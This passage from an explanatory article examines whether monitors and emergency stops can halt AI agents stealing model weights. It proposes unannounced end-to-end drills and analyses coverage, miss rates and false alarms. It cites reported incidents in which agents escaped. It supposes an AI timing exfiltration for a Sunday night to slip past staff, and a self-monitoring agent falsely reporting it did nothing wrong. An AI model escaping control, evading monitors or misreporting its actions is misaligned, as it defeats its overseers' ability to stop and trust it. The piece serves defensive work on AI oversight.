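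Fifteen days is far too long for a theft that takes hours, so in such a case the duty to maintain a working stop would matter more than the government's power to order one. The bill also covers only systems that companies offer to others, and it excludes incidents during structured testing. It probably would not have covered the Hugging Face breach, which began in a test and mostly involved an unreleased model.

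### Testing the whole chain

Trying a stop is the only convincing way to find out whether it comes in time. Replaying an old incident tests part of the process. When OpenAI replayed the July records through its new monitors, they alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents' escape and more than 30 hours before the breach, according to Business Today. But a replay doesn't show whether someone would have answered the alert or whether the stop would have worked, and in September the stop failed even though the alert came promptly.

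A better test is an unannounced drill that covers everything from the first signal to a confirmed stop:

1. A small team starts a harmless imitation of an attack, such as sending a dummy file as large as the model's weights to a computer that the company owns. The responders don't know about it.
2. The clock starts at the first observable act, not at the alert.
3. The team records when the monitor flags the act, when a person reads the alert, when someone decides to stop and when the stop takes effect.
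4. The clock stops only when independent instruments confirm that no data is leaving and that no copy or leftover program is still running.
5. The team repeats the drill on nights, weekends and holidays, and with a key person or the usual messaging system unavailable.

The company should compare its slowest drill times, as well as the average, with the time budget. Suppose nine drills take 20 minutes each and the tenth, on a Sunday night, takes six hours. The average is 54 minutes, well within the 4.4 hours needed to copy the model at one gigabit per second, but an AI that knows the staff rota would wait for a Sunday night, when the stop would come too late.

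The drills also have to include work that the monitors don't cover. If a monitor covers 60 percent of the work and catches 95 percent of the attacks there, it catches 57 percent of attacks overall. Catching every attack in the work it covers would raise the overall rate to only 60 percent, whereas extending the monitor to 90 percent of the work would raise it to about 86 percent. More coverage takes more computing power. OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power used to run the monitored models.

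Small samples are another reason for caution. If a system catches every attack in 60 trials, its true miss rate could still be about 5 percent, because a system that misses one attack in 20 has about a 5 percent chance of passing all 60. Ruling out a miss rate above 1 percent with the same confidence takes about 300 trials without a miss. A company that passes one full drill a month for a year has shown only that its failure rate is probably below 22 percent. It can test the automatic parts thousands of times, but it can't run that many drills that require waking staff.

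Even thousands of trials provide little evidence about attacks that nobody thought to include. In some trials, therefore, skilled people should try to defeat the system, as the METR researcher did at Anthropic.

Published timings for fully automated responses are still rare. In *AIR*, Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026) built a system in which an agent checks after certain steps whether it has caused an incident. If so, it tries to contain and repair the damage, then ends its task.

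| Type of agent | Average check | Average response | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and running code | 6.9 seconds | 10.5 seconds | 17.4 seconds |
| Controlling a simulated robot | 8.6 seconds | 22.2 seconds | 30.8 seconds |
| Using a web browser | 11.7 seconds | 25.9 seconds | 37.7 seconds |

These times are short enough for most of the thefts considered here, but they come from a much easier problem. The check runs after each step, so a file deleted in that step is already gone. The agent also judges its own actions, so a misaligned agent could report that it had done nothing wrong. Xiao and colleagues warn against comparing these figures with the days or months that human intruders stay undetected, because the figures cover single steps rather than whole breaches.

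The system detected more than 90 percent of incidents and raised no false alarms in 85 harmless tasks. With so few tasks, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3.5 percent. At a million sessions a day, that rate would mean as many as 35,000 unnecessary stops daily.

A company should decide before a drill what it will do if the stop comes too late. It could tighten the cap on outgoing data, slow the agents or suspend the work until it passes a new drill. If it waits until a drill has failed, it will make that decision under commercial pressure, with the agents still running.
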